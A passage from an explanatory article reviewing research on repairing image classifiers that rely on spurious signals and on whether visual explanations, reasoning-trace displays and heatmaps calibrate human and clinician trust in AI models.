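| Blond hair / sex | 72.7 | 72.7 | 74.5 | 79.1 | 0.23 |
| Cancer cells / hospital | 55.3 | 55.3 | 81.3 | 78.7 | 0.52 |
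| Type of ovarian follicle / its size | 65.9 | 65.9 | 79.8 | 83.9 | 0.53 |

The follicles are the most realistic case. Growing follicles in rat ovaries have extra layers of cells and are usually larger, so a network can do well using size alone. A heatmap would not easily show this, since size isn't located in any one part of the image.

The researchers compared four kinds of teacher on the images of squares. A human looked at each pair of images and accepted or rejected the altered one. An oracle, a second network trained on data without the spurious correlation, made this decision automatically. The third was a program that checked whether the change was in the right part of the image. The fourth decided at random.

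The first three all improved the network, and the oracle did best. The random teacher was included to test whether extra, varied training images would help regardless of the teacher's decisions. It reduced the network to guessing. This shows that the teacher's decisions matter, but it isn't an ideal control, because it adds wrongly labelled images, which do harm of their own. The column for random alterations gives a fairer comparison. Those images came from the same diffusion model but weren't aimed at the network's weaknesses, and they helped much less or not at all.

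All the results in the table come from the oracle. A hospital that had the data to train such an oracle could use it instead of the faulty network. Bender and colleagues point out that the competing methods received perfect labels for the spurious signal, but the oracle is at least as big an advantage. They tried the human teacher only on the squares, where anyone can see whether the square or the background has changed. It would be much harder to tell whether an altered X-ray still shows a pre-pubertal hand.

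The quality of the altered images also matters, because an image can change a network's answer without helping to repair the network. In the other 2025 study, Bender and colleagues tested several image generators with the same simulated teacher. On the cancer images, an older generator called DiME flipped the network's answer 93 percent of the time, but the gain was −0.04. Their own generator flipped it only 53 percent of the time and had a gain of 0.22.

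### One decision per direction of change

Judging thousands of image pairs takes a lot of expert time. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, reduced the work to one decision for each kind of change. They start from a foundation model, a large pretrained network that turns an image into a list of numbers, and a dictionary of directions in the space of those numbers, one of which might stand for hair colour. To alter an image, they move its numbers along one direction as far as the values found in real images allow, and a diffusion model generates the new image.

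Since a direction is supposed to have the same meaning in every image, the teacher can look at a single collage of before-and-after pairs and label the whole direction as real, spurious or unrealistic. With Q directions, M models to repair and J altered images for each combination, the number of decisions falls from Q × M × J to Q. For 10 directions, three models and 100 images, the teacher makes 10 decisions instead of 3,000.

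On the squares this worked as well as asking an oracle about every image (a gain of 0.80 against 0.79). On the photographs of blond and dark-haired people, the gain fell from 0.33 to 0.21. The directions for faces are less cleanly separated, so one label can be wrong for many of the images it covers. These figures come from single training runs. The researchers also made the human decisions themselves, so the results don't show how well a user who doesn't know the signal would do.

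In a test with photographs of fireboats and lifeboats, the researchers selected the training images so that a jet of water predicted "fireboat". The repair raised accuracy from 93.4 to 98.1 percent on photographs without a jet, but only from 98.8 to 99.3 percent on those with one. One would expect this pattern if the classifier had stopped treating the missing jet as evidence against a fireboat.

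The result for freight cars and passenger cars is weaker than its gain suggests. The classifier partly relied on rail tracks, and the repair raised average group accuracy from 96.4 to 97.2 percent, a reported gain of 0.22. But the test set had 28 freight cars and 17 passenger cars with tracks, and the classifier had misclassified one of each. Correcting the misclassified freight car alone would raise the average by 0.9 points, slightly more than the whole improvement. When a model makes few errors before the repair, papers should report the number of test images alongside the gain.

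### Removing concepts and retraining

A concept bottleneck model is designed to be inspected. It scores an image for concepts such as "hooked beak" or "beach", then calculates its answer from those scores, usually as a weighted sum. A user who thinks "beach" shouldn't count can remove it by setting its weight to zero.

In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025), six computer science graduate students marked spurious concepts in models that distinguished waterbirds from landbirds and models that distinguished cats from dogs. Each student worked with two kinds of model, one with image patches as concepts and one with words. The table shows the results for birds, where a water background was correlated with waterbirds and a land background with landbirds. "Worst group" is the lowest accuracy for any combination of bird type and background.

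| Repair | Patch model, average (%) | Patch model, worst group (%) | Word model, average (%) | Word model, worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 71.9 | 63.5 | 25.8 |
| Removal only | 92.6 | 74.4 | 61.2 | 13.9 |
| Removal and ordinary retraining | 92.4 | 72.5 | 66.9 | 33.2 |
| Removal and CBDebug | 93.7 | 79.4 | 73.6 | 51.9 |

Removing concepts helped the patch model slightly but made the word model perform worse on the group where it already performed worst. The word model had only about 10 to 30 concepts and had relied heavily on the backgrounds, so removal left it with few concepts to use. Ordinary retraining used the same biased photographs, and new background concepts replaced the old ones. In one word model, "beach" and "forest" were among the most important concepts before removal, and "water" and "bamboo" were among them after retraining. A developer who checked only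 that the removed concepts were gone would have missed the new ones.

CBDebug, the method that Enouen and Galhotra propose, changes the training data as well. It records how strongly each photograph activates the concepts that the user marked. A small classifier then learns to tell the real combinations of these activations and labels from combinations with shuffled labels. If η is its estimate of the probability that a combination is shuffled, the photograph gets the weight

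u = η / (1 − η)

A photograph of a waterbird on a beach is typical of the real data, so η might be 0.2 and the weight 0.25. A waterbird in a forest is unusual, so η might be 0.8 and the weight 4, which makes that photograph count 16 times as much in training as the beach one. CBDebug also adds pictures of the unwanted concepts to photographs with low weights, without changing their labels.

This doubled the word model's worst-group accuracy, but the results varied a lot across the six sessions, with a standard deviation of 16 points. The students also agreed on only about half of the spurious word concepts for birds, compared with 98 percent of the patches. The sessions tested repair after a clear warning, because the instructions described the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow and the researchers had put likely spurious concepts on the list.

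The researchers then replaced the students with a language model, which let them try more datasets. For a model that classified hair colour, CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy from 8.7 to 51.3 percent but lowered average accuracy from 76.2 to 68.7 percent. Whether this is an improvement depends on how common each group is where people use the model and how much harm the errors do.

### Switching off and rewriting internal parts

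Editing a trained network avoids the need to retrain it. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) tests a very small edit to a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to find features in the network and picked seven ImageNet classes with known spurious signals. For each class, they traced the features that contributed to the model's answer on a single image and switched off the spurious one, such as graffiti for "freight car".

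Overall accuracy hardly changed, falling from 84.9 to 84.8 percent. The researchers also measured how well the network separated images of the real object from images with only the spurious signal, such as graffiti without a freight car. The average AUC rose from 0.854 to 0.904, close to the 0.917 of a method that analyses all the training images of each class.

This is a good result for a repair that takes so little effort, but it doesn't show whether the network still recognises freight cars that have no graffiti. Overall accuracy doesn't show this either, because it is averaged over 1,000 classes. If a loss of 0.1 points fell entirely on the seven edited classes, their average accuracy would drop by about 14 points. The researchers don't report accuracy for those classes with and without the signal.

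Switching off a feature also helps less if the network stores the same information elsewhere. Bender and colleagues compared their counterexamples with deleting the spurious direction from a foundation model's output and retraining the classifier on top of it. Deletion produced gains of 0.53 on the squares and 0.23 on hair colour, compared with 0.85 and 0.71 for counterexamples. They explain that a foundation model spreads a concept over several overlapping directions, so removing one leaves the others. The melanoma network that stayed sensitive to rulers and plasters after losing 40 neurons probably had the same problem.

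Yang and colleagues rewrite weights instead. They take an image with a spurious patch and a clean copy, and choose a layer that contributes strongly to the difference between the network's two outputs. They then change that layer's weights W so that the patched image causes nearly the same activity there as the clean one:

W′ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

Here k* is the patched image's input to the layer, C summarises the layer's usual inputs, and Λ is a list of numbers that the method adjusts. For an input k, the edit adds Λ multiplied by the dot product (C⁻¹k*) · k to the layer's output. If the dot product is zero, the output doesn't change, so the edit can change the layer's response to the patch without affecting its response to most other inputs.

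The experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a patch added to many training images of one class. Each repair used 20 cleaned images. The table gives the accuracy over all ten classes and for the affected class alone.

| Network | All classes (%) | Affected class, no patch (%) | Affected class, with patch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0 | 94.4 | 100.0 |
| Ordinary further training | 93.5 | 89.0 | 99.6 |
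| P-ClArC (removes the signal's direction) | 88.3 | 16.9 | 17.1 |
| Edited weights | 94.0 | 94.3 | 94.4 |

P-ClArC almost closed the gap between images with and without the patch, but only because the network could no longer recognise the class at all. A developer who measured only that gap would count the repair as a success. The failure is also hard to see in the overall accuracy of 88.3 percent, which averages over ten classes when only one collapsed. Only the edited network both closed the gap and kept its accuracy.

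### From a repair to trust

Even a successful repair may leave a model that deserves little trust. Yang and colleagues also edited a network that distinguished benign from malignant skin lesions and had learned to treat coloured patches on the skin as a sign of a benign lesion. Before the edit, it correctly classified 87.5 percent of benign lesions with a patch and 61.5 percent of those without. Afterwards, the figures were 62.5 and 61.0 percent. The network had stopped relying on the patches, but it still misclassified nearly four in ten benign lesions, so the repair had mainly exposed how poorly it performed the real task.

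The loss of 25 points on patched lesions could also affect patients. The old network would raise fewer false alarms than the repaired one at a clinic where patches do go with benign lesions, but it would miss cancers at a clinic that puts patches on malignant ones. A doctor should therefore trust the repaired network less for some uses and more for others, and developers who say only that they have "fixed" the model leave this out.

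A repair is also little evidence about faults that nobody has looked for. Finding one fault can be a reason to suspect others, because the same flaw in the data often produces several. If hospitals with younger patients add a tag, they may also use different scanners or exposure settings, and a network that can no longer use the tag may learn to use those instead. Bender and colleagues found that their counterexamples improved networks even without a planted correlation, and they suggest that other, unknown spurious signals were partly responsible.

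To show that a repair is real, a developer needs test images that were not used to find or correct the fault. For the hand X-rays, she should have pre-pubertal and older hands, each with and without the tag, and enough images of each combination that one or two can't decide the result. A real repair raises accuracy on the combinations the original network got wrong, such as older hands with the tag, without a large loss on untagged hands. She should report the accuracy for all four combinations as well as the overall figure, because an average can hide a class that the network no longer recognises.

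She should also recompute the spurious score for the tag. This tests for the tag directly but not for other traces of the hospital, so she should also test the network on X-rays from hospitals that contributed nothing to the training data. Finally, she should compare the repaired network, over several training runs, with one retrained for the same time without the correction. Otherwise the improvement could come from extra training or from chance.

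## Experiments on whether trust comes to match the model

Once the developer has repaired and retested the hand X-ray network, the radiologist's trust in it should change to match its quality. To find out whether visual explanations move trust in the right direction, an experiment has to measure both the person's trust and the model's quality, but many experiments measure only trust.

### Ratings, acceptance and distance from accuracy

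The most common method is a questionnaire on which people rate a system from 1 to 5 on, for example, how reliable it seems. This measures trust as an attitude, but the ratings have no fixed relation to the model's performance. A radiologist who gives a network 4 out of 5 doesn't necessarily expect it to be right 80 percent of the time. Ratings can show whether people prefer a better model to a worse one, but not whether they trust either too much.

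Another method is to count how often people accept the model's outputs. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on reliance and point out that agreement alone doesn't show whether people were right to agree. They may also have reached the same answer by themselves. In 20 of the 22 experiments, people therefore gave their own answer first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their minds. This allows two more precise measures:

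relative AI reliance = P( person switches to the right answer, given that the person was wrong at first and the AI was right )

relative self-reliance = P( person keeps the right answer, given that the person was right at first and the AI was wrong )

Someone who always follows the AI scores 1 on the first measure and 0 on the second.

Researchers can also ask people to estimate the model's accuracy in percent and subtract its actual accuracy. This puts trust and trustworthiness on the same scale, but the result depends on which cases the actual accuracy is measured on, because the model's accuracy on a large test set may differ a lot from its accuracy on the 15 cases that a participant saw. A participant who answers "80 percent" for every output of a model that is 80 percent accurate also gets a difference of zero, even if she can't tell right outputs from wrong ones.

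These measures often give different results, since people sometimes accept answers from a system they doubt. Raees and Papangelis conclude that trust ratings don't necessarily show whether people rely on a system appropriately.

A single measure can be misleading. In an invented example, people accept 70 percent of the outputs from each of two networks, one 90 percent accurate and the other 60 percent. A new display then raises acceptance to 85 percent for both. The task has only two possible answers, and people accept right and wrong outputs equally often.

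| | 90% accurate, before | 90% accurate, after | 60% accurate, before | 60% accurate, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs accepted (%) | 70 | 85 | 70 | 85 |
| Distance from accuracy (points) | 20 too low | 5 too low | 10 too high | 25 too high |
| Wrong outputs accepted, per 100 cases | 7 | 8.5 | 28 | 34 |
| Right outputs rejected, per 100 cases | 27 | 13.5 | 18 | 9 |
| Person's own accuracy (%) | 66 | 78 | 54 | 57 |

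A researcher who tested only the better network would report that the display improved calibration, and one who tested only the worse network would report that it did harm. Averaged over both, the distance is 15 points before and after. People's accuracy rises with either network, because both are right more than half the time and following them more often pays off. But people still can't tell the good network from the bad one, or a right output from a wrong one. The second ability can be measured as

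discrimination = P(accept | output right) − P(accept | output wrong)

which is zero in every column of the table. A display that calibrates trust should increase this difference, or make people accept more from the better network and less from the worse one.

### Studies of the level of trust

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined the results of 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.19 between explainability and trust. They call this moderate in the abstract, but by their own scale a correlation between 0.1 and 0.3 is weak. Differences in explainability account for about 4 percent (0.19 squared) of the variation in trust.

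The studies' results also differ by more than chance would explain. Given the spread that Atf and Lewis report, the true correlation in any one study could easily be close to zero or close to 0.4, so the average is a poor guide to how a particular heatmap will affect a particular group of people.

The meta-analysis doesn't compare trust with how good the models were. Its correlation would be positive even if every explanation raised trust in good and bad models alike, as in the invented example. Some of the correlation may also come from how the studies measured explainability and trust. Atf and Lewis required statistics typical of questionnaire research, so in some studies the same participants probably rated both how well a system explains itself and how much they trust it. Someone who likes a system tends to give high ratings on both.

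An experiment avoids that problem by changing the explanation and keeping everything else the same. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people seven visual explanations, including a LIME chart for heart attack risk and a heatmap of a faulty circuit board. Each person saw all seven both with and without a caption written by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. With captions, average trust in the predictions rose from 3.76 to 4.01 on a five-point scale, and people's sense of understanding the model from 3.61 to 3.96. Almost all of the increase in trust was associated with the increase in perceived understanding.

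The experiment neither varied nor measured whether the predictions were right, so we don't know whether the extra trust was deserved. Perceived understanding doesn't establish whether it was, because people can be wrong about how well they understand, as Baer and colleagues found with simulated heatmaps.

The captions also went beyond explanation, because Truss and colleagues instructed the language model to present each picture as a decision support tool and to include any relevant accuracy improvements. The circuit-board caption ends with a result from an earlier study, in which heatmaps raised inspectors' balanced accuracy from 88.6 to 96.3 percent. This could easily make someone trust the model more, whatever the heatmap shows. A test of calibration would need to include some pictures that reveal a fault, such as a heatmap with colour on the hospital tag, where a good caption should reduce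 trust.

Trust can even rise while accuracy falls. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) compared ordinary image classifiers with classifiers trained on images altered to fool them. This adversarial training makes gradient maps less grainy. In a third version, they also smoothed the network's internal activity. They showed maps from all three to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision, who rated how much each map made them trust the classification.

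| Training | Average trust rating (1 to 5) | Accuracy on clothing images (%) | Accuracy on small photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.0 | 89.9 | 90.9 |
| Adversarial | 3.1 | 79.9 | 80.5 |
| Adversarial with smoothing | 3.1 | 80.3 | 80.8 |

The students rated the adversarially trained classifiers a point higher, although these made about twice as many errors on ordinary images. The students weren't necessarily wrong, because adversarial training makes a classifier much harder to fool (on the photographs, accuracy under attack rose from 4.8 to 54.3 percent), and they were rating individual classifications, which may have been correct. But the maps didn't show them how hard a classifier was to fool or whether a classification was correct. On a standard test, the cleaner maps were also at most slightly more faithful, so the ratings probably reflect how sensible the maps looked.

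Ratings like these don't show whether people would act on their extra trust. Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, therefore defined trust as the share of a model's answers that people follow. Their participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Without help they were right 51.1 percent of the time, about chance, while a linear classifier was right 87 percent of the time. Groups of 80 people saw the classifier's answers, either alone or with extra information. For one group, Lai and Tan highlighted the ten words in each review with the largest weights in the classifier, and for another they highlighted ten random words.

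People followed 78.7 percent of the answers with the real highlighting and 73.4 percent with the random highlighting. Both figures were significantly higher than for answers alone. The difference suggests that people got something useful from the real weights, but the random highlighting also made people follow the classifier more, even though it contained no information about the classifier.

People also followed the classifier more when Lai and Tan told them it was about 50 percent accurate, which would make it useless, than when they heard nothing about its accuracy. Adding that it was "correct 5 out of 10 times" largely removed the effect. Apparently people took the first statement as a sign of quality without working out what the number meant.

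The experiment used only one classifier, so it couldn't test whether people trust a good model more than a bad one. Lai and Tan did compare how often people followed the classifier's right and wrong answers. People followed the right ones more often in all five groups that saw the answers, but the difference was significant in only two groups, including the one with random highlighting but not the one with real highlighting.

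In the group with real highlighting, people followed the classifier's answer 78.7 percent of the time and were right 72.5 percent of the time. Because there were only two possible answers, we can work out from these figures that they followed about 79 percent of its right answers and 74 percent of its wrong ones, a discrimination of only about 5 points. If they had followed 78.7 percent of the answers at random, they would have been right about 71 percent of the time. Nearly all of their improvement over guessing therefore came from following a good classifier often, as in the invented example.

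### Better and worse models

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, varied both the model and the explanation. Their 286 participants classified 15 tweets as offensive or inoffensive, first unaided and then with a classifier's answers on screen. The classifier was right 97, 76 or 3 percent of the time, and the 3 percent version had been trained on reversed labels. Participants saw highlighting on four words that determined the classifier's answer, on four random words, or on none.

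The researchers checked the highlighting by running the classifiers on the four words alone. The classifiers gave the same answer as for the whole tweet at least 97 percent of the time with the faithful words, and 72 to 77 percent with random words.

The table shows participants' average score on a trust questionnaire. The last two columns show how often they changed their answer to match the classifier's, as a percentage of the opportunities to do so.

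| Classifier's accuracy (%) | Highlighting | Trust rating | Switched to a right answer (%) | Switched to a wrong answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97 | Faithful | 2.7 | 32 | 36 |
| 97 | Random | 2.7 | 19 | 17 |
| 97 | None | 3.0 | 26 | 6 |
| 76 | Faithful | 2.6 | 27 | 12 |
| 76 | Random | 2.2 | 19 | 13 |
| 76 | None | 2.6 | 33 | 11 |
| 3 | Faithful | 1.9 | 17 | 7 |
| 3 | Random | 2.0 | 25 | 7 |
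| 3 | None | 2.0 | 33 | 9 |

People trusted more accurate classifiers more, and none of the explanations raised the trust ratings for any classifier. The best classifier was rated 0.4 points higher than the middling one without highlighting, but only 0.1 points higher with faithful highlighting. On these figures, the explanation made the ratings slightly less sensitive to the difference between the two classifiers.

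For the best classifier, faithful highlighting appeared to reduce trust when measured by questionnaire but to increase it when measured by how often people switched to the classifier's wrong answers. People who saw the highlighting rated the classifier lower than those who saw none, but made these switches six times as often. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that people answer a questionnaire attentively but accept suggestions with less thought.

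Subtracting the last column from the one before it gives a version of discrimination for changed answers. With the best classifier, it was 20 points without highlighting and −4 with faithful highlighting. It fell from 22 to 15 with the middling classifier and from 24 to 10 with the worst. Random highlighting also did worse than no highlighting with all three classifiers. This is a bad result for explanations, but it rests on few observations. A classifier that is 97 percent accurate makes at most about one mistake in 15 tweets, so each participant had about one chance to follow it when it was wrong. Papenmeier and colleagues call this measure ambiguous and say that it needs validation.

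Random highlighting made people follow the classifier more in Lai and Tan's experiment, but here it lowered the trust rating of the middling classifier from 2.6 to 2.2. Lai and Tan measured how often people followed the classifier, whereas this figure is a rating. The difference in task probably matters too. Most people can recognise an offensive tweet, so they notice when the classifier is wrong and when the highlighted words are irrelevant. Lai and Tan used fake hotel reviews, which most people can't recognise, so they can't tell that random words are irrelevant.

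Participants also rated the worst classifier as much less predictable than the best one, although the two are equally predictable because one always gives the opposite answer to the other. The ratings therefore seem to reflect how often a classifier agreed with the participants' own judgement. Such agreement is a sensible guide to quality for tweets, but a poor one for hand X-rays if the viewer can't judge bone age.

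A display could help more if it showed differences between models that users can't see in the outputs. Unsupervised DeepView tries to do this by drawing each image in a dataset as a dot and marking the ones on which a model is uncertain. An image counts as uncertain if the model is unsure of its answer or if an attacker could probably change that answer by manipulating the image. The display also shows examples of certain and uncertain images.

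Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, showed 100 people these displays for two models that read handwritten digits. The researchers gave the same accuracy figures for both, but one model had many more uncertain images. That model had been trained without regularization, a technique that generally helps a model cope with new data. People rated it less trustworthy, reliable and competent, giving it an average of 3.5 against 2.9 for the other on a six-point scale where 1 is best.

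Since the stated accuracies were equal, the display must have caused at least some of this difference. This shows that people can read the display and that it influences their trust. It is less clear whether their trust matched the models, because the researchers had told participants what uncertainty meant and didn't report a measured difference in quality between the models. A model that is uncertain about badly written digits may be more useful than one that is confident about everything. Of the 85 people who explained their judgment, 36 mentioned the number of uncertain dots and 29 mentioned whether the labels on the example images made sense. The second approach is better because it checks whether the model is uncertain about the right images.

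Plain numbers also affected trust. All 196 participants, including 96 who never saw the DeepView display, compared a model that scored 99 and 80 percent on two sets of images with one that scored 95 and 90 percent. They trusted the second more, which is reasonable because the first had probably memorised some of its data. People who saw DeepView were no more satisfied with the explanation than those who saw only numbers, and didn't trust it more on a standard scale. Several DeepView users found the coloured background confusing.

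### Skin lesions with five introductions

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) compared people's trust with the actual accuracy of the predictions they had seen. The 418 participants, all in the UK and mostly without medical knowledge, assessed an AI's predictions for 15 photographs of skin lesions. Each photograph came with a score for the risk of melanoma, a score for how reliable the prediction was, and an attribution map made with Integrated Gradients. Participants rated their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its probable accuracy from 0 to 100. The most accurate estimates of the AI's performance earned a bonus, which encouraged participants to take care without favouring high or low ratings.

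Before starting, each person read one of five introductions to the system:

- One contained no example predictions.
- One had two examples in which the AI was confident.
- One had two examples in which it was unconfident.
- One had an example of each.
- One had an example of each and also disclosed a limitation: slight rotation, blurring or a change in brightness can greatly alter the prediction and the map, even though the lesion is the same.

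Each person also received one of five sets of cases, which differed in how often the AI was wrong and in what way. Ventura and colleagues measured how far people's trust was from six performance benchmarks, including accuracy, precision (the share of melanoma warnings that were right) and recall (the share of melanomas that the AI caught).

Compared with the introduction that had no examples, disclosing the limitation significantly improved the calibration of case-by-case trust on three of the six benchmarks and of accuracy estimates on four. It made no reliable difference on a 30-item trust questionnaire after the task. Whether the examples showed confident or unconfident predictions hardly mattered. The introductions explained only about 3 percent of the variation in case-by-case calibration, so even the best of them had a small effect.

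The set of cases explained far more, about 31 percent for trust. Ventura and colleagues take this as a sign that people noticed how good the predictions in their set were, but the figure would be high even if nobody had noticed. If everyone gave a rating of 70 whatever they saw, they would all be 5 points off with a set on which the AI is 75 percent accurate and 15 points off with one on which it is 55 percent accurate. The set would then explain all of the variation in calibration, even though it had no effect on people's trust.

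The raw trust ratings are a better measure of how much people responded to the cases, because they don't include the benchmark. The set of cases explained 6.4 percent of the variation in these ratings. People did respond to the cases, but much less than the calibration figure suggests, and they may have responded more to the scores on the screen than to the errors.

Participants showed no steady improvement over the 15 cases. Their trust fell slightly as they went on, but the decline was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for the introductions. The researchers couldn't obtain a reliable statistical model of how calibration changed over time. Participants never saw the correct diagnoses, so those who couldn't recognise melanoma themselves had no way to tell from experience whether the AI was usually right. Developers who let users try out a system before relying on it should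 therefore tell them the right answers afterwards.

Average trust was 70 out of 100, which didn't differ significantly from the average accuracy of the predictions people saw. Ventura and colleagues warn that this apparent calibration may be a coincidence. People tend to choose a number around 70 on many scales, and the AI's accuracy happened to be close to that. The three ratings for each case were also highly correlated (0.87 to 0.93). Either people don't distinguish trust from expected accuracy, or they moved all three sliders to about the same place to save effort.

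Everyone in the experiment saw the attribution map, so the results don't show whether the map improved or worsened calibration. An experiment that isolated its effect would give people both right and wrong predictions, with the map for some participants and without it for others, and calculate

effect of the map = discrimination with the map − discrimination without it

Raees and Papangelis summarised which changes to a system improve appropriate reliance. They list explanations that show important features and those that show similar examples as having no effect, each based on two or three experiments. Methods that make people think before they accept an answer did better. These include cognitive forcing, such as requiring people to commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. But 20 of the 22 experiments used people without special expertise, and seven used a simulated AI, so these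 results may not apply to specialists using a real system.

### Displays of reasoning traces

Some language models write out a reasoning trace before they answer. A user can read the trace to decide whether to trust the answer, but it can be very long and repetitive. In *RETRACE*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) built a system that makes traces easier to inspect. A second language model divides the trace into phases, such as defining the problem and checking a solution, and summarises each one. The user explores the phases as nested boxes or along a timeline, and can open any phase to read the original text.

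Eighteen people each judged three traces from the model DeepSeek-R1, one as plain text and one in each of the two displays. Among other tasks, they decided whether the model's answer was correct and said how confident they were in that decision.

| | Plain text | Timeline | Nested boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements of the answer (of 18) | 17 | 16 | 17 |
| Median confidence in the judgement (1 to 5) | 5 | 4 | 5 |
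| Median rating of the reasoning's soundness (1 to 5) | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Median quality of participants' summaries (0 to 2) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The displays probably helped people follow the reasoning. Participants wrote better summaries of the model's strategy and found the task easier, and they also reported a significantly lower workload with the nested boxes. They estimated much more accurately how much of the trace was checking, though partly because both displays showed that proportion directly.

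Participants scored nearly perfectly in all three conditions, so the experiment could detect almost no difference in calibration. The timeline condition differed from the others by a single participant. Felder and colleagues attribute the high scores to easy questions. One problem only asked for the sum of 48 and half of 48, which participants could work out without reading the trace. The results don't support Felder and colleagues' claim that visualizations of reasoning calibrate trust by showing the real path to an answer. Some participants did become more doubtful when they saw how often the model rechecked itself, but others became more confident.

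The higher soundness rating for the nested boxes could be a warning sign, because the reasoning for each problem was the same in every condition. If the difference is more than chance, the layout made identical reasoning seem sounder. To test whether this matters, researchers would need problems that participants can't easily solve, with some wrong answers that follow from plausible reasoning. If a display calibrates trust, people should reject more of those wrong answers without rejecting more right ones.

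Even that test would concern only what the model wrote. Felder and colleagues don't claim that a trace accurately reflects the model's internal computation.

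## Studies of clinicians reading with heatmaps

Most participants in the trust experiments, including those who judged photographs of skin lesions, had no special training in the task. Doctors know what a fracture or a tumour looks like, so they may be better at noticing when a heatmap highlights the wrong thing. Researchers test this with reader studies, in which clinicians diagnose cases whose correct diagnosis the researchers already know, for example from a tissue sample.

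A complete reader study measures clinicians' accuracy alone, with a model's output, and with both the output and an attribution map. Suppose radiologists judge 80 percent of hand X-rays correctly alone, 88 percent with the network's answer, and 89 percent with the answer and a heatmap. The whole system has added nine points, but the heatmap only one:

effect of the map = accuracy with output and map − accuracy with output alone

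A study that skips the middle condition can't separate the two.

Average accuracy can also hide harm. Suppose a model is right in 95 percent of cases, and a heatmap raises doctors' accuracy by 1 percentage point in those cases but lowers it by 15 points in the rest. The average effect is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 15 = 0.2 points, so the heatmap appears slightly helpful even though it makes doctors much more likely to err when the model is wrong.

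If everyone reads the same images first without the heatmap and then with it, the second reading also benefits from memory and an extra look. Researchers can avoid this by leaving several weeks between readings and reversing the order for half of the readers, or by giving the heatmap to only half of them.

### A review of 51 studies

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, searched five databases up to November 2025 and found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical image models. Attribution maps appeared in 37 of them, and Grad-CAM was the most common method.

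The studies are mostly small, with a median of 10 participants. Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60 percent of them as having a high risk of bias, 25 percent as moderate and 15 percent as low. (Their counts of 31, 13 and 8 add up to 52, so at least one is wrong.) They automatically rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as high risk. This rule is strict but reasonable, because one or two unusual readers can decide the result of such a small study.

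The table shows how many studies found that explanations had a good or bad effect, counting only studies that measured the outcome explicitly.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Usefulness in practice | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
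| Safety when the model is wrong | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The results for understanding, trust and usefulness come largely from clinicians' own ratings, which can be too high. In one of the better studies, 27 ophthalmologists often understood a model's outputs less well than they thought. An earlier review, *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, found a significant positive link between explanations and trust in four of seven imaging studies, but this also doesn't show whether the models deserved the trust.

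The more rigorous studies that Ud Din and colleagues describe are less favourable to attribution maps. When 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer, they were less accurate with maps of the tumour's location than with the simplest version of the model's output. Sixteen orthopaedists did no better when researchers added coloured maps to the predictions. In an emergency department, 45 physicians received predictions and Grad-CAM heatmaps for chest X-rays during routine work and didn't change their diagnoses. This is weak evidence about the heatmaps in particular, since the physicians apparently ignored the predictions as well. A result from practice at three centres is more encouraging, with a significant improvement in grading narrowed neck arteries.

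Ud Din and colleagues conclude that explanations based on examples look more promising than heatmaps. These include similar past cases and images altered until the model changes its answer. Their main evidence is an experiment in which 118 people rated altered images above LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation for understanding, trust and satisfaction. But those people weren't medical experts, and their ratings have the same weakness as the favourable ratings of heatmaps. Two small studies with doctors are more relevant. In one, 16 doctors saw similar cases and their accuracy rose from 78.8 to 80.9 percent. In the other, ten doctors saw evidence for and against a diagnosis, which helped them diagnose more accurately and calibrate their trust better.

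### Thirty-five neurosurgeons

One of the low-risk studies, *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, used all three conditions. Jin, Fatehi and colleagues recruited 35 neurosurgeons, 21 of them still in training, to classify brain tumours as glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade, or a lower grade. Each read up to 25 MRI scans. For each scan, they answered first on their own, again after seeing the model's prediction, and a final time after seeing a heatmap.

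| Condition | Average accuracy (%) | Compared with the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 82.5 | |
| With the model's prediction | 87.7 | p = 0.002 |
| With the prediction and heatmap | 88.5 | p = 0.35 |

The model's prediction helped the average doctor get about 1.3 more of 25 scans right. Adding the heatmap raised that by another 0.2, which could easily be chance. Jin and colleagues had compared 16 attribution methods and picked SmoothGrad because it agreed best with the model's decision process, so a careless choice of method is unlikely to explain why the heatmap added so little.

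Ud Din and colleagues nevertheless count this study among the 23 with a positive effect on decisions, citing the rise from 82.5 to 88.5 percent. The improvements in some of the other 22 may also have come mainly from the model's prediction, so the count of 23 overstates the evidence that explanations help.

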